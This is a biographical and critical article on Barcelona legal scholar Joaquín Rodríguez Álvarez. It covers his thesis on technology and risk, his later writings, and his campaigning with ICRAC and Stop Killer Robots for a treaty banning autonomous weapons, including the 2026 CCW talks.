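# Joaquín Rodríguez Álvarez: a Barcelona legal scholar working to ban autonomous weapons

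## Training and academic posts in Barcelona

Joaquín David Rodríguez Álvarez is a Spanish legal scholar at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB). He works on technology, risk and human security, which treats the safety of people, rather than states, as the aim of security policy. Outside the university, he is mentioned mostly in connection with the debate over autonomous weapons. He wrote a 2018 book on them with Roser Martínez Quirante, an administrative lawyer at UAB, and an author note in the Catalan journal IDEES lists him among the promoters of the Stop Killer Robots campaign in Spain. He signs his work as Joaquín Rodríguez, Rodríguez Álvarez or Rodríguez-Álvarez, which makes his publications harder to trace.

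An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats often call these weapons LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapon systems, and campaigners call them "killer robots". States have not agreed on a single definition. Font Gregori (2024), in *Inteligencia artificial y armas autónomas*, gives the example of a system that attacks when it recognises the shape of a vehicle or a person who fits a certain profile. She wrote that few types existed at the time and that armed forces used them only in very limited circumstances. Rodríguez Álvarez (2022), in *La sociedad civil ante el desafío del armamento letal autónomo*, argues that such weapons could change the nature of armed conflict. Critics usually ask for "meaningful human control", meaning that a person with enough information and time must decide on each use of force.

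States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where a group of governmental experts has debated them for more than a decade without producing a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), regards the draft text by the group's chair as a solid basis for one, and would ban only the most unacceptable autonomous weapons. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a separate body, is a network of academics. ICRAC, Human Rights Watch and Mine Action Canada were among seven non-governmental organisations that decided to lead an international campaign against killer robots, according to the prologue to *Inteligencia artificial y armas letales autónomas* (2018), by Martínez Quirante and Rodríguez. The seven organisations presented the campaign at the British Parliament in April 2013, and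 Stop Killer Robots is now a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Rodríguez has co-written reports for the Centre Delàs d'Estudis per la Pau, a peace and disarmament research centre that opened in Barcelona in 1999. Autonomous weapons are one of several issues it works on. The centre published *La necessitat i la possibilitat de prohibir les armes explosives*, by Farrés, Brunet and colleagues, as part of a project against explosive, nuclear and lethal autonomous weapons, with money from the town council of Sant Cugat del Vallès.

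### Degrees

The fullest account of Rodríguez's early career is an undated interview he gave, after January 2024, for the alumni pages of the Institut Barcelona d'Estudis Internacionals (IBEI). He says he was finishing his studies in Germany and looking for a master's degree in international relations that would teach him skills he felt his undergraduate education had lacked. He doesn't name the German university or the subject he studied. IBEI lists him in its class of 2008. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's 2015-16 staff list, *Profesorado Master Universitario en Prevención y Gestión de Riesgos en la Comunidad*, gives his specialism at IBEI as peace and security studies.

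A master's dissertation from the following summer probably belongs to the same degree. Rodríguez's research profile at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona (UAB) lists *Sociedad de clases y democracia capitalista* ("Class society and capitalist democracy"), dated 15 July 2009 and directed by F. Serra Massansalvador, but gives no degree or programme. If "class of 2008" refers to the year of entry, the dates fit, since a one-year master's would end in the summer of 2009, and Rodríguez does speak of "the year I spent at IBEI". If it refers to the year of graduation, the dissertation is a year too late. The 2015-16 staff list is better evidence that the two match, because it credits him with only one master's degree, the one from IBEI. However, class and capitalism are not obvious topics for peace and security studies, and he could have taken a further UAB degree and later left it off his CV.

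After IBEI he interned at Doctors Without Borders and then took a job at a UAB research centre, where he worked on a white paper about protecting Catalans who work abroad for non-governmental organisations. The interview gives no dates for either position. He also took a postgraduate course in project management at the Centro de Altos Estudios Universitarios of the Organisation of Ibero-American States. The date of the course is also unknown, but it must have been before the 2015-16 staff list.

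The doctorate is much better documented. UAB awarded it on 3 July 2015 for *La civilización ausente* (2015), a thesis on how law might govern technology under uncertainty. Rodríguez turned the thesis into a book of the same title (Rodríguez, 2016), in which he dates the research to the years 2011 to 2015. The university's record lists three thesis directors, Anna Garcia Hom, Ramon Jordi Moles Plaza and Martínez Quirante, but in the book's dedication Rodríguez thanks only Martínez Quirante as his director. He also thanks Manuel Ballbé, who taught human security at UAB.

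Sources differ on the subject of his doctorate. The UAB staff list describes him as a doctor in "Derecho Público Global" (global public law). His author note in IDEES describes a PhD specialising in the relations between society and technology and in risk analysis. In the IBEI interview, he describes a doctorate on the social impacts of technology, "particularly artificial intelligence". The thesis record names no programme, so it does not resolve the difference.

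The staff list deserves the most weight because it dates from the academic year after the award, and a colleague on it, José Julián Isturitz, also reports a UAB doctorate, from the "Programa de Derecho Público Global". So a programme of that name existed. The wording in IDEES and in the interview reads more like a description of what Rodríguez studied than the name of a degree. If so, the sources don't really conflict. The mention of artificial intelligence is harder to reconcile with the thesis, whose abstract is about health technologies and smart cities and does not mention AI. He may have been describing the doctorate in the light of his later work.

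### Teaching and research posts

By 2015-16 Rodríguez was teaching on the undergraduate degree in prevention and security at EPSI, the UAB-affiliated School of Prevention and Integral Safety and Security. He coordinated the students' work placements and their Erasmus exchanges with other European universities. He was also on the staff of an online UAB master's degree in the prevention and management of risks in the community, together with Martínez Quirante and Ballbé. The UAB staff list gives a subject area for every other lecturer on the master's but leaves his blank, so it is unclear what he taught.

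In the same period he taught at the University of Barcelona, which is separate from UAB, on an Erasmus Mundus master's in the innovation and regulation of chemical products. Its subject was far from his degree in international relations, but he taught the philosophy of science and risk analysis, which are close to the subjects of his doctorate.

Much of his research in these years was about cities. He coordinated Leading Cities in Barcelona, an international network of cities that studied urban life and how it adapts to the mass adoption of new technology. In the IBEI interview, Rodríguez says it grew out of his work with several universities during his doctorate, and describes it as a Boston non-profit that brings technology companies together with city government decision-makers. The two descriptions differ somewhat. The organisation may have changed between 2015 and the interview, or each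 text may have been written to suit its readers. He remained involved, and the UAB research profile lists a project called Leading Cities from July to December 2022, with Martínez Quirante as principal investigator and Rodríguez as co-principal investigator.

The German Academic Exchange Service backed the other urban project, "Cities in Crisis", which examined how the economic crisis had affected cities and metropolitan regions in southern Europe and their potential for sustainable development. The staff list includes a Routledge book of the same name among his publications, along with two German-language titles from Nomos, one on migration and integration in Europe and one on European identity and prosperity.

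After the doctorate, by his own account, he divided his time between Leading Cities and a post as "associate professor" at UAB. The English title is probably a misleading translation of *profesor asociado*, a part-time contract in Spain for people whose main job is outside the university. It ranks well below *profesora titular*, the tenured post Martínez Quirante has held since 2003. He may have taught administrative law, her field, but neither he nor the university specifies the subject.

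The author note in IDEES also lists him as a researcher in the UAB foundation, alongside his teaching at EPSI and the local coordination of Leading Cities. The note is undated, but a footnote in which Rodríguez Álvarez cites the article dates the article to May 2020. The note therefore most likely describes his posts around that time, not necessarily his current ones.

### Present role

Rodríguez left Barcelona during the pandemic, first for Mexico and then, in 2022, for Saudi Arabia, to work on NEOM, the kingdom's project for a new urban region. In January 2024 he and colleagues set up Afkar Collective, a company in the United Arab Emirates that advises on very large property developments in the Gulf and elsewhere. Its declared focus is rebuilding cities after wars and disasters.

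He kept his ties to UAB after the move. His UAB research profile lists him as principal investigator on a Stop Killer Robots grant from May to August 2021 and co-principal investigator on another from May to November 2025. It also lists the Leading Cities project of 2022. In the IBEI interview he gives two current positions, chief executive of Afkar Collective and "Adjunct Professor" in UAB's Faculty of Law. That title would also fit a *profesor asociado*, and a part-time contract would explain how he can hold a university post in Barcelona while running a company in the Gulf. His rank in 2026 is unconfirmed because the interview is undated and the research profile gives no rank.

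The profile gives no department either. The university's catalogue entry for Rodríguez Álvarez's 2022 article on the Stop Killer Robots campaign lists him in the Department of Public Law and Historical-Legal Sciences. This affiliation is plausible, since Martínez Quirante was coordinating doctoral studies in that department when Rodríguez Álvarez took his doctorate, but the information is four years old.

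The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's guides to its main administrative law courses do not name him among the staff, either for *Dret Administratiu II* in 2025-26 or for *Administrative Law I* and *Administrative Law II* in 2026-27. This is only weak evidence that he has stopped teaching. Each guide to the second course leaves three places open for external lecturers, the guide to the first lists one seminar group without a teacher, and part-time staff are the most likely to fill such gaps. He could also be teaching a different course, or teaching at EPSI, where the latest evidence of him is the IDEES note from about 2020.

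His editorship is his only current academic role with a firm date. In December 2025, Rodríguez Álvarez (2025) introduced himself in *Editorial* as the new editor of *Derecho Animal*, UAB's journal of animal law, also called *Revista de Derecho Animal* and *Forum of Animal Law Studies*. He wrote of resuming publication, which suggests the journal had paused. He also thanked Susana Navas Navarro, the outgoing dean of the law faculty, for supporting his appointment, and her successor for confirming that support. So the faculty was willing to let him edit one of its journals while he ran a company abroad, whatever his contract. The handover must have been recent, since Rodríguez Puerta (2025) had signed the previous volume's introduction, also titled *Editorial*, as director earlier that year.

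## Research on technology, law and risk

Rodríguez builds *La civilización ausente* around a story from Plato's *Phaedrus*. The god Theuth presents his inventions to King Thamus, who praises some and criticizes others. Theuth expects writing to make the Egyptians wiser, but Thamus answers that it will weaken their memory and give them only the appearance of wisdom. Throughout the book, Theuth stands for technology, and Rodríguez asks who plays Thamus today. His first candidate is the law, but he thinks it can't do the job as it stands, because it regulates the consequences of a technology only after they have arrived. Apart from medical technologies, which must pass safety checks, public authorities rarely assess a new technology before it goes on sale.

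When Rodríguez Álvarez began his research for the book, he thought that people who could build Wikipedia could manage almost anything, and he wanted to propose rules for a more open technological system. Four years later he had concluded that technology threatened the survival of our culture, and perhaps of the species. He admits in the introduction that his starting hypothesis failed, and that a thesis cannot offer concrete solutions to such a complex problem.

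### Technology as material culture

In *La civilización ausente*, Rodríguez defines technology as the whole of a society's material culture, meaning the knowledge of processes and techniques that lets people make tools, more than the tools themselves. This definition includes fire, the wheel and writing. Following the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, he suggests that magic may have been one of the first technologies. He finds the usual definitions too narrow because they treat technology as applied science, although people have always used techniques that did not come from science.

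The broad definition lets him compare civilisations, and his favourite is ancient Greece. He believes that the Greeks could have turned their science into machines but chose not to out of self-control. As one piece of evidence, he cites Ellul again for the story that Archimedes destroyed his machines once they had confirmed his calculations. Rodríguez regards the Greeks' deliberate restraint as proven, which seems too strong. He concedes that science and technique were less sharply separated than the story implies, and he mentions that the Greeks left manual work to slaves. Slavery would have reduced their need for machines, whatever their philosophy. This objection matters because Greece is his main example of a civilisation that chose to limit its technology.

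### Co-production and determinism

Rodríguez takes the idea of "co-production" from Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology. Designers work with what people in their culture want and allow, and the things they design then change the culture. He accepts this but asks which influence is stronger, and looks to internet search for the answer. The writer Eli Pariser showed that Google tailors its results, so two people in one house may see different lists for the same search, though most people assume everyone gets the same one. Users wanted personalisation, but it now makes it harder for them to see past their own opinions. Rodríguez concludes that technology has the stronger influence.

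The example doesn't quite support his point. A company wrote the ranking rules and could rewrite them, so the example could just as well be about business. He also cites Frank Geels's study of water supply and hygiene in the Netherlands between 1850 and 1930, in which Geels stresses how hard it can be to tell whether the technical or the social change came first.

Technological determinism is the view that technology drives social change. Although Rodríguez considers technology a threat, he adopts a soft version of this view as the theoretical basis of the thesis and criticises only the hard version. Determinists usually hold that technology develops along its own path and has built-in effects on any society that takes it up. He illustrates this with the historian Lynn White's account of the stirrup. Stirrups let a rider swing a sword without falling off, which made mounted warriors formidable.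 These warriors also needed long training, special horses and armour, and according to White, feudal society developed to pay for them.

Hard determinists add that nobody can change the outcome. Soft determinists, as Rodríguez describes them, are like dice players who can't choose the number but might learn it before the dice land, in time to prepare. He sides with them because he wants to design a system for governing technology, and hard determinism implies that technology can't be governed. That gives him a reason to want hard determinism to be false, but no evidence that it is. Ellul, his main example of a hard determinist, is also a poor fit. In a passage that Rodríguez quotes at length, Ellul writes that the outcome becomes inevitable only if people abdicate their responsibilities.

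The main rival theory is that society shapes technology. MacKenzie and Wajcman, who study the social construction of technology, argue that culture, politics, economics and regulation largely determine how innovation proceeds and how it affects society. Rodríguez replies that different cultures grow more alike when they adopt the same technology, and he cites studies of digital democracy and of health care. This counts against the most extreme social theories. However, technologies usually arrive with companies and laws that could also explain the convergence.

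Rodríguez's second reply is to the charge that determinism is reductionist because it explains a complex whole by one of its parts. He says this can't apply to him, since he uses "technology" to cover all of material culture. That answers the charge, but the broader his definition is, the less informative it is to say that technology drives history.

He also believes that nobody, institutions included, can stop, ban or limit a new technology without offering a more efficient alternative. He cites social networks in countries that have banned them, with a partial exception for China, which slowed the Western networks by building its own. This view is hard to reconcile with his campaign soon afterwards for a ban on a class of weapons, unless the ban comes early enough.

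He reconciles determinism with choice through timing. In his terms, a technology "crystallises" when institutions have reorganised themselves around it, and he considers the change irreversible from then on. Before that, there is a window for choice, which he describes in three phases.

| Phase | What happens | Power to decide | Information about effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Funders choose a line of research | High | Low |
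| Midstream | Researchers develop the technology | Medium | Medium |
| Downstream | The product spreads and interests form around it | Low | High |

David Collingridge described the same dilemma in 1980, and it is usually named after him. Rodríguez favors intervening partway through a technology's development, although he admits that the data at that point are usually too limited for clear predictions. The time available to intervene may also be shrinking. By his figures, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million users, television 13 years, the internet four years and the mobile game Angry Birds 35 days.

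### Is technology neutral?

Theuth presents his inventions as neutral, and Rodríguez thinks most of Western society has shared this view since the Enlightenment. The view is more defensible than it may sound, because a knife can cut bread or a throat, and we blame the person who uses it. Saying that the knife itself carries values would excuse that person.

Rodríguez bases his answer on Bjørn Hofmann's work on values in medical technology. Hofmann argues that technology widens what doctors can do and so forces them to ask what they should do, which brings facts and values in medicine together. Rodríguez adds that evidence-based medicine can reduce patients to near outsiders in their own illness. He sees a parallel in democracy, where voters take part in a process without full information about it.

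A defender of neutrality could grant most of this and reply that new options raise moral questions, but people still do the choosing. Rodríguez has a better answer elsewhere in *La civilización ausente*, where he writes that once a technology is established, its design tends to dictate how people behave. That would put values in the object as well as in its user. He doesn't develop the point in his discussion of neutrality, even though he retells its most famous example there. The political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that the planner Robert Moses had made overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor people and minorities away from the beaches. Rodríguez declines to discuss the story because Woolgar and Cooper had already answered Winner in 1999.

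### What he asks of law

Rodríguez bases his demands of the law on the idea of the "risk society", a term from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck. Beck argued that modern societies routinely generate risks through the way they run advanced technology, and that wealth doesn't guarantee protection from them. Rodríguez thinks this changes legal responsibility. People used to blame natural disasters on fate, but after Hurricane Katrina many believed that the authorities could have reinforced the flood defences in time, so they looked for someone to hold responsible.

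He then divides risks into two kinds. Experts can measure "potential" risks and foresee them at the design stage, so the authorities can prevent them. "Non-potential" risks stay invisible until people use the technology. For example, nobody can calculate how genetically modified microbes will spread, because they interact with too many other things. He argues that society can govern such risks only through rules and procedures that involve both the state and people outside government. The labels are confusing, and the second category mixes harms that nobody can foresee with fears that exist mainly in the public's mind.

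Rodríguez's most detailed example is water fluoridation, a technology that people feared. Opponents, mainly in English-speaking countries, said that it damaged health, did too little good for its cost and was hard to dose. Rodríguez thinks clinical trials refute these objections. According to the evidence he cites, fluoridation reduces tooth decay in children and adults, and its only known side effect at the recommended dose is a cosmetic change in children's teeth. The dispute continued anyway. American far-right activists in the Cold War called fluoridation a communist plot, and one doctor, Charles Bett, described it as a better weapon than the atomic bomb, because Americans had placed the fluoride beside their own water supply. Rodríguez concludes that proof of safety and efficacy no longer determines whether people will accept a technology, so assessors must also study politics and ethics.

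Rodríguez Álvarez proposes bringing more people into decisions, and his fieldwork looked at projects of this sort in Barcelona, Hamburg, Lisbon and Zapopan, Mexico. The fluoride dispute is an awkward example for this proposal because wider participation could have given more weight to people who were, by his account, wrong. He wants to improve the public's understanding of science at the same time, but he also says academic arguments hardly work against conspiracy theories.

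The precautionary principle lets authorities restrict an activity before anyone has proved that it does harm. Rodríguez Álvarez warns that opponents could invoke it against any new technology, since some risks are unpredictable by definition. Instead of having the law block everything uncertain, he proposes assessing a technology's social effects while researchers are still developing it and using real-time indicators for early warning.

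### From technology to the system behind it

By November 2020 he had changed his mind about what to blame. Rodríguez Álvarez (2020), in *The Eco-technological transition*, blamed "the system within which this technology arises", meaning capitalism, rather than technology itself. The essay repeats much of the book, including co-production, the broad definition of technology and Ellul's warning against fatalism. The new influence is Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist who traced the ecological crisis to an economic system that has to keep growing.

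Rodríguez's proposed remedy changed more than his theory. In 2016 he wanted to protect representative institutions from erosion by technology. In 2020 he called liberal democracy a "myth" and hoped that communities would govern technology themselves, with the municipality as the centre of political life and blockchain supporting institutions without a state. He doesn't explain how a town could solve the original problem of controlling technology that companies develop and sell worldwide.

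Rodríguez Álvarez describes technology as an amplifier of human will, a phrase he credits to Kentaro Toyama, and argues that this makes it value-laden. But an amplifier gets its values from its user, so the comparison partly concedes, perhaps unintentionally, the view that a tool such as a knife is neutral. He adds that technology also shapes the will, and gives the calendar as an example. It began as an aid to farming, and the ability to predict eclipses later became a means of control.

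He repeats the argument in Spanish in a chapter of *Digitalización de la guerra, lo humano, el arte y los espacios urbanos y productivos* (edited by González López, Hernández Mar and Rozga Luter, 2021). He compares the current technological revolution to the Neolithic one, and says that the key to AI's impact is the delegation of decisions about people's lives, from credit scores to university places. He insists that AI only simulates intelligence. That was a judgement about the systems of the time, and his point about delegation does not depend on it, since people will presumably hand more decisions to a more capable system. He also criticises groups that want social change for giving technology too little attention, or for accepting it uncritically.

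He has since written on a wider range of subjects. The Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists a 2023 article on the climate crisis and the energy transition, which he describes as a move from "neomedievalism" to "technomedievalism". Neomedievalism usually refers to a world in which states share power with companies and other bodies, as medieval kings shared it with the Church and the nobility. A 2024 article covers hunger as a weapon and food security during and after armed conflict. He had already written about food in the 2020 essay, where he attacked the "terminator gene", a modification that makes a crop's seeds sterile, as a threat to food sovereignty.

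In October 2025 he turned to European law with an article on what the European Coal and Steel Community can teach about overcoming digital fragmentation and building a European data space. Six countries had founded that community in the 1950s to put their coal and steel under a common authority. A supranational body is a surprising model for someone who had recently hoped for institutions without a state. Still, his profile at the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists green anarchism among his theoretical approaches, and in the 2016 book he had already called it one of the most interesting movements critical of technology.

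His turn to animal law also has roots in his earlier work. In his chapter for González López and colleagues, he rejected a humanism that puts human beings at the centre of everything, and proposed the preservation of life as a goal that could unite the species. His five-page editorial for the animal-law journal in December 2025 has the words continuity, excellence and "global commitment" in its title. The university profile places his research on the legal protection of animals within global law and human security. This is an awkward fit because human security is about people, so he will have to stretch the concept or show that people's safety depends on that of animals.

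## Campaign work and reports for a ban treaty

Rodríguez campaigns against autonomous weapons through ICRAC, a network of academics, and through Stop Killer Robots in Spain. He and Martínez Quirante signed as ICRAC members in *Tecnología y deshumanización*, published in the 2019-2020 yearbook of the Spanish peace research centre CEIPAZ. He may have joined earlier, since the two had published a book on autonomous weapons in 2018. His Revista IDEES author note describes him as a promoter of Stop Killer Robots, and by 2022 he had become its coordinator for Spain.

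His article of that year in the Spanish journal *PAPELES* includes a short history of both organisations. According to Rodríguez Álvarez, the roboticist Noel Sharkey warned of robot wars in *The Guardian* in 2007 and then founded ICRAC with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Rob Sparrow. Their first statement proposed banning armed autonomous systems and robotic weapons in space, and limiting the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems. Stop Killer Robots, which took shape at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012, chose the narrower aim of banning fully autonomous weapons. Some of his dates need checking, since he describes a follow-up meeting as "barely a day later" but dates it 20 April. He counted more than 180 member organisations in 2022, and Inter Press Service has since reported over 270.

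### In Geneva

The author note to *Ante el abismo de la inteligencia Artificial*, a 2021 chapter, describes him and Martínez Quirante as delegates to the CCW. He takes part as a campaigner and academic, not as a representative of Spain. He attended the group of governmental experts' meeting of 2 to 6 March 2026 as a member of ICRAC and an accredited academic observer, according to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona's *The Faculty of Law participates in the CCW GGE sessions in Geneva* (2026). He represented the law faculty's Manuel Ballbé Chair in Human Security and Global Law and attended with Abdulkarim Baybah, a doctoral candidate.

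The faculty credits Rodríguez with helping to prepare and promote ICRAC's proposals, so it is hard to tell which ideas were his. ICRAC wanted a clear legal standard under which people always decide on targets and the use of force. It also warned that autonomous weapons could escalate conflicts and destabilise relations between states. The faculty attributes only one argument to Rodríguez himself, about democracy. He said that automating critical military functions could change the balance between institutions, citizens and the armed forces, so the rules should be transparent, auditable and open to public participation. He had made similar demands of technology policy in general in his thesis.

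He has said little to the press about the campaign in his own name. His views appear mostly in articles and university news. Tica Font Gregori, a co-founder of the Centre Delàs, is easier to find as a spokesperson.

### Grants and the Centre Delàs

The research portal of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona lists four grants from the international campaign.

| Period | Principal investigator | Rodríguez's role | Others on the team |
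|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2021 | Rodríguez | Principal investigator | None listed |
| April to September 2022 | Martínez Quirante | Collaborator | Font, Brunet, Ruiz Benedicto, Ribes Cabañes, Perceval Camps, Vilaró Lozolla |
| October 2022 to March 2023 | Martínez Quirante | Collaborator | Font, Brunet |
| May to November 2025 | Martínez Quirante | Co-principal investigator | None listed |

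The portal doesn't list the grant amounts or the team members' affiliations. Only Font and Pere Brunet have a clear link to the Centre Delàs. Font co-founded it, and Brunet co-wrote several of its publications. Rodríguez led the first grant alone but was only a collaborator in 2022, the year he moved from Mexico to Saudi Arabia. The move may explain the change, though that spring's larger team would also have needed someone in Barcelona to run it.

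Rodríguez Álvarez himself seems to be an outside collaborator of the Centre Delàs. He co-wrote its Report 39 in 2019 with Brunet, Font and Xavier Mojal, and he shared two grants with Font and Brunet. But his author notes in *PAPELES* and IDEES list his university posts and campaign roles without mentioning a position at the centre, which he would probably have included if he had one. In the *PAPELES* article, he also lists the centre among the groups that made the Spanish campaign possible, alongside Gernika Gogoratuz, CEIPAZ, Amnesty International's Spanish section and others.

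### Report 39 and its authors' arguments

Report 39, *Nuevas armas contra la ética y las personas* ("New weapons against ethics and people"), covers both remotely piloted and autonomous armed drones. Rodríguez later cited it for the claim that countries including Russia, China, the United States, Britain, Israel and South Korea were developing missiles, tanks, ships, aircraft and submarines that could operate without a human controller. Font Gregori cites it in explaining that autonomous weapons, unlike older automated defences, could operate outside narrow limits of time and place and learn to adapt to their surroundings.

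Her own article develops the distinction between anti-missile systems and autonomous weapons. An anti-missile system follows rules that its programmers wrote, so engineers can trace a failure to a particular setting and correct it. An autonomous weapon, as she defines it, relies on a neural network trained on data, and nobody can say which part of the network caused a mistake. She divides an attack into five tasks: finding possible targets, choosing one, tracking it, deciding to attack and attacking. In conventional systems, soldiers choose the target and decide to attack, but an autonomous weapon performs all five tasks.

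This definition leaves out weapons that choose targets by fixed rules, however deadly. Border sentry guns in South Korea and Israel, which she classes as automated, can warn an intruder and then fire without an order. A treaty that followed her definition could allow such a gun but ban a better one that used machine learning.

Font also sets out the case for autonomous weapons. Their defenders say that robots might obey the laws of war better than people do, because they feel no fear, rage or desire for revenge, process more information than soldiers and don't need to protect themselves. She accepts that robots wouldn't rape or torture unless programmed to, but replies that emotions also restrain soldiers. In her example, the law might allow a soldier to shoot a child who is carrying a gun, but the soldier may think of his own child and try to capture this one instead. Whether emotions cause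 more cruelty than they prevent is an empirical question, and she offers no evidence on it.

She is more convincing on politics. Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers face less opposition at home, which makes it easier to start wars. However, that is just as true of remotely flown drones, which a ban on autonomous weapons would leave in service. Report 39 treats drones and autonomous weapons together, which makes sense for this argument.

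### The 2022 case for a ban

In the *PAPELES* article, Rodríguez gives legal, ethical and technical reasons for a ban. On legal grounds, he argues that nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will comply with international humanitarian law, now or in the foreseeable future. They would struggle to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm proportionate. They are also less predictable than other weapons, and often nobody can reconstruct how they reached a decision. That makes it hard to carry out the legal reviews that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons.

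He would "perhaps" allow an exception for some tightly specified circumstances. This is a large concession, because a state that wants to use such weapons only at sea, or only against incoming missiles, could claim the exception. The legal argument therefore supports strict limits more easily than the complete ban he wants.

His ethical argument is about whether people may let a machine decide to kill at all, however accurate it is. He connects this question with human dignity and the value of human life. But he states the argument in only a few lines and doesn't explain why a decision by an algorithm violates a victim's dignity more than a decision by a soldier.

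The technical argument begins with bias in the data. A facial recognition system may fail to identify a Black woman because its developers, deliberately or not, left people like her out of the training data. He links this to the campaign's focus on women, racialised people, people with disabilities and indigenous communities, whom such weapons could harm most. He calls this focus "intersectional". Better data would fix some of these errors, so on its own this argument supports improving the systems rather than banning them.

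Automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, is a harder problem. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a US Patriot anti-missile system identified a British warplane as a legitimate target and shot it down, killing both crew members. A Patriot later shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. Rodríguez stresses that there were humans in the loop both times. This is why campaigners insist that human control be "meaningful", since a person who approves whatever the screen shows controls very little. But a ban on fully autonomous weapons wouldn't cover the Patriot, which Rodríguez classes as semi-autonomous.

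Rodríguez Álvarez asks for a ban on researching, developing and using autonomous weapons, and for another on any weapon algorithm that is not "100%" reliable. No system that has to recognise targets in the real world is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, the second ban would therefore rule out nearly all modern missile defence, and few states would sign a treaty that did so.

His definition has a similar problem. He describes autonomous weapons as systems able to carry out critical phases such as selecting "and/or" eliminating targets, which would include software that selects targets but leaves a person to fire. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots uses a narrower definition in *Elementos clave de un tratado sobre armas totalmente autónomas* (2019), which applies the term to weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. People can still dispute what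 "meaningful" means, but a supervised air defence system would at least remain legal.

Rodríguez says civil society has to make the public aware of the danger and get states and the UN to act. The Spanish campaign has organised conferences and university classes, produced reports and videos, and kept in touch with political parties in the hope that Spain would take a position in international forums. Tica Font adds in an undated Xarxanet interview that the Centre Delàs meets members of the parliamentary defence committee and tries to stay in contact with the Spanish ambassador responsible for the issue. It also campaigns in universities, mainly among law and computer engineering students.

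Both rely on public opinion to move governments. Rodríguez cites Ipsos polls in which large majorities in several countries oppose these weapons. Font is less hopeful, saying that society isn't yet concerned about the issue and that young people in particular are fascinated by technology. The two views are compatible, since people can oppose something when a pollster asks and never think about it otherwise. But governments have little to fear from such opposition, especially in Russia and China, two of the three powers he blames for the deadlock.

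### The 2025 treaty report

Rodríguez returned to the subject with Brunet in *Por una prohibición de las armas autónomas: argumentos para un tratado vinculante* ("For a ban on autonomous weapons: arguments for a binding treaty"), dated 22 October 2025. The university's portal classes it as a 20-page commissioned report but lists no publisher or client. The date falls within the period of the last campaign grant, which probably paid for the report, although the portal doesn't list Brunet on that grant's team. The report has had little visible impact, and the portal's counter shows three downloads.

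The title commits the authors to a legally binding ban, not a voluntary code or a political declaration. It doesn't specify which weapons they would ban, and Rodríguez's position on that may have changed. In 2022 he warned that the deadlock could tempt states to agree on tactical and operational rules for autonomous weapons, which would amount to accepting the weapons. The proposals he took to Geneva in March 2026 include rules of roughly this kind. At a minimum, ICRAC wanted a ban on systems that can't guarantee adequate human control, along with positive obligations to ensure human judgement and requirements for transparency, oversight and accountability.

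The two positions are compatible if "autonomous weapon" means only a system without adequate human control. States would then ban such systems and regulate the rest. If he still uses his wider 2022 definition, ICRAC's minimum would permit some weapons that he wanted to abolish. Campaigners often ask for less in a negotiation than in a magazine article, so the difference may only be tactical.

ICRAC's minimum is also close to what the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants. The ICRC says its "dual approach" of prohibitions and regulation has broad support, and argues that clear rules would also help developers by sparing them expensive redesigns and legal risk.

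### Where the treaty talks stand

The UN General Assembly has been much more willing to act than the CCW. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, with 152 votes in favour, and a second a year later that led to consultations in New York in May 2025, as Inter Press Service reported. Its third, *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025), adopted in December 2025, affirms that international law applies to these weapons. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for another (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). These resolutions aren't binding, so they are easier to support than a treaty.

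The CCW's best chance to start treaty negotiations was its review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 21 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, had proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested a slower timetable, ending in 2028. By midweek, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

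The CCW decides by consensus, however, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for the pro-treaty group Lex International, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

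States now have until 2028 to develop an instrument, but they haven't decided whether it will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement, though she conceded that the glass could look half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls it a postponement, which seems closer to the truth. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. In March, the Barcelona law faculty already thought such an agreement would be difficult to reach that year.

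The delay matters more to Rodríguez than to most campaigners because he argues in his thesis that the chance to choose ends once a technology has crystallised. Activists told the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, that drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few conflicts but have not been widely deployed. By his theory, there is still time for a ban, though perhaps not much.

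### The objections, and Spain

The United States prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with international humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of a report in *The Guardian*. Russia, the United States and Israel all opposed a timetable for binding rules. Britain didn't join the 50 states, led by Ireland, that called for a strict negotiating mandate.

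Rodríguez only partly answers the view that existing law is enough. If autonomous weapons can't comply with humanitarian law, the law already forbids their use, so a defender of the American position could say that no treaty is needed. His better reply is that each state conducts the legal reviews of its own weapons, so other states have little reason to trust the results if even the designers can't trace how a system reaches its decisions. Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert group, said in March that states agree that humanitarian law applies, but that specific standards hardly exist.

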